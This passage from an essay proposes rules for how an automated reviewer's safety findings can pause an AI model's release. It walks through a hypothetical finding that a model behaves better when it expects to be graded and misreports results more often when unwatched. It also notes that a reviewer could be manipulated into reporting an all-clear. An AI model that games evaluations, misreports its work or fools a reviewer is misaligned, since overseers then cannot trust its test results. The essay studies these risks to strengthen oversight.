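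Giving the automated reviewer the final decision would go too far. Nobody has a good record of how often its safety findings are correct, it can produce fluent arguments for wrong ones, and it can't take responsibility for the result. For the same reasons, a lack of findings shouldn't count as approval.

The most obvious objection to a pause is the delay, which might even make the world less safe if a less careful competitor benefits from it. This is a good argument for pausing only the step in question, such as a public release, while testing and other work continue. It is also an argument for reviewing an early draft, when an inquiry might delay nothing.

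Another objection is that the rule is too weak, because the developer can still dismiss every finding. The Opus 4.8 case partly supports this concern, since Anthropic agreed with the main objection and still released the model without the measurement. The rule needs a decision-maker who is not responsible for the release date, and an outsider who can read the reasons for dismissing a serious finding.

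People could also try to manipulate the reviewer. Someone might plant false evidence in an internal document to delay a rival's project. The damage would be limited, because a person checks the evidence before deciding whether to continue the pause. Manipulating the reviewer into reporting nothing would be worse, since people rarely investigate an all-clear, and this is one more reason to give an all-clear no authority.

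Finally, an AI reviewer could produce more findings than the staff can handle. At 10 minutes each, sorting 200 findings before a release would take about 33 hours. If five of the 200 cite evidence of possible catastrophic harm, only those five should be able to pause anything. Staff can merge duplicates, send back findings that cite no evidence, and leave minor ones to the authors, as the kernel developers' argument over compulsory replies suggests. If too many findings still qualify as serious, the developer should openly tighten the definition instead of letting busy staff ignore the list.

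### One finding from report to record

The objection about training-gaming shows how this could work. The procedure below is hypothetical, and so are its results.

On the first day, the reviewer submits the finding in a fixed format. The finding quotes the draft's claim that speculation about graders did not affect the model's behavior, and states that none of the listed evaluations tests whether behavior changes when the model expects a grade. The system saves the reviewer's version and full instructions with the finding.

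A safety researcher who didn't write the draft checks the finding against the list of evaluations and confirms it. She distinguishes it from the stronger claim that the model games its training, for which there is little evidence so far. She still rates the finding as serious, because many of the assessment's good results depend on the model behaving the same way outside tests. That rating pauses the public release, while internal testing continues.

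On the second day, the draft's authors reply in writing. They can't close the finding themselves. They also don't argue with the reviewer, because some models retract correct findings under pressure. If they know of an experiment the reviewer didn't see, they add its results and rerun the review without their own conclusion.

No such experiment exists, so the team runs one, giving the model two versions of each of 1,000 tasks. The versions are identical except that one contains signs that somebody will grade the work. Suppose the model misreports its results in 2.0% of tasks without these signs and 0.5% of tasks with them. The gap of 1.5 percentage points is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The model behaves better when it expects a grade, so the problem described in the finding is real. The official in charge keeps the release on hold until the team has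 reduced the misreporting or added safeguards that catch it, and the authors correct the draft.

Suppose instead that the rates are 1.0% and 0.8%. A gap that small could easily be chance, though a true gap of up to about one percentage point would also fit the results. The official can reasonably end the pause, but the authors should state the test's limits alongside their claim. Because the finding was serious, an outside reviewer reads the authors' reply and the results before the dismissal takes effect. If nobody has decided by the deadline, the pause continues, so the company can't dismiss a finding by ignoring it.

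The dismissed finding then joins the others from which the company draws its follow-up sample, with a record like this one:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding | No evaluation tests whether the model behaves differently when it expects a grade |
| Source | Reviewer's version, instructions and date |
| First check | Correct; confirmed by a researcher who did not write the draft |
| New evidence | 1,000 tasks in two versions; misreporting in 1.0% without signs of grading and 0.8% with them |
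| Decision | Release may proceed; limits of the test added beside the claim |
| Decided by | Named official, after an outside reviewer read the file |
| Reason | No clear difference found; a gap above about one percentage point is unlikely |
| Reopen if | A larger test finds a difference, or a new version of the model speculates about graders more often |
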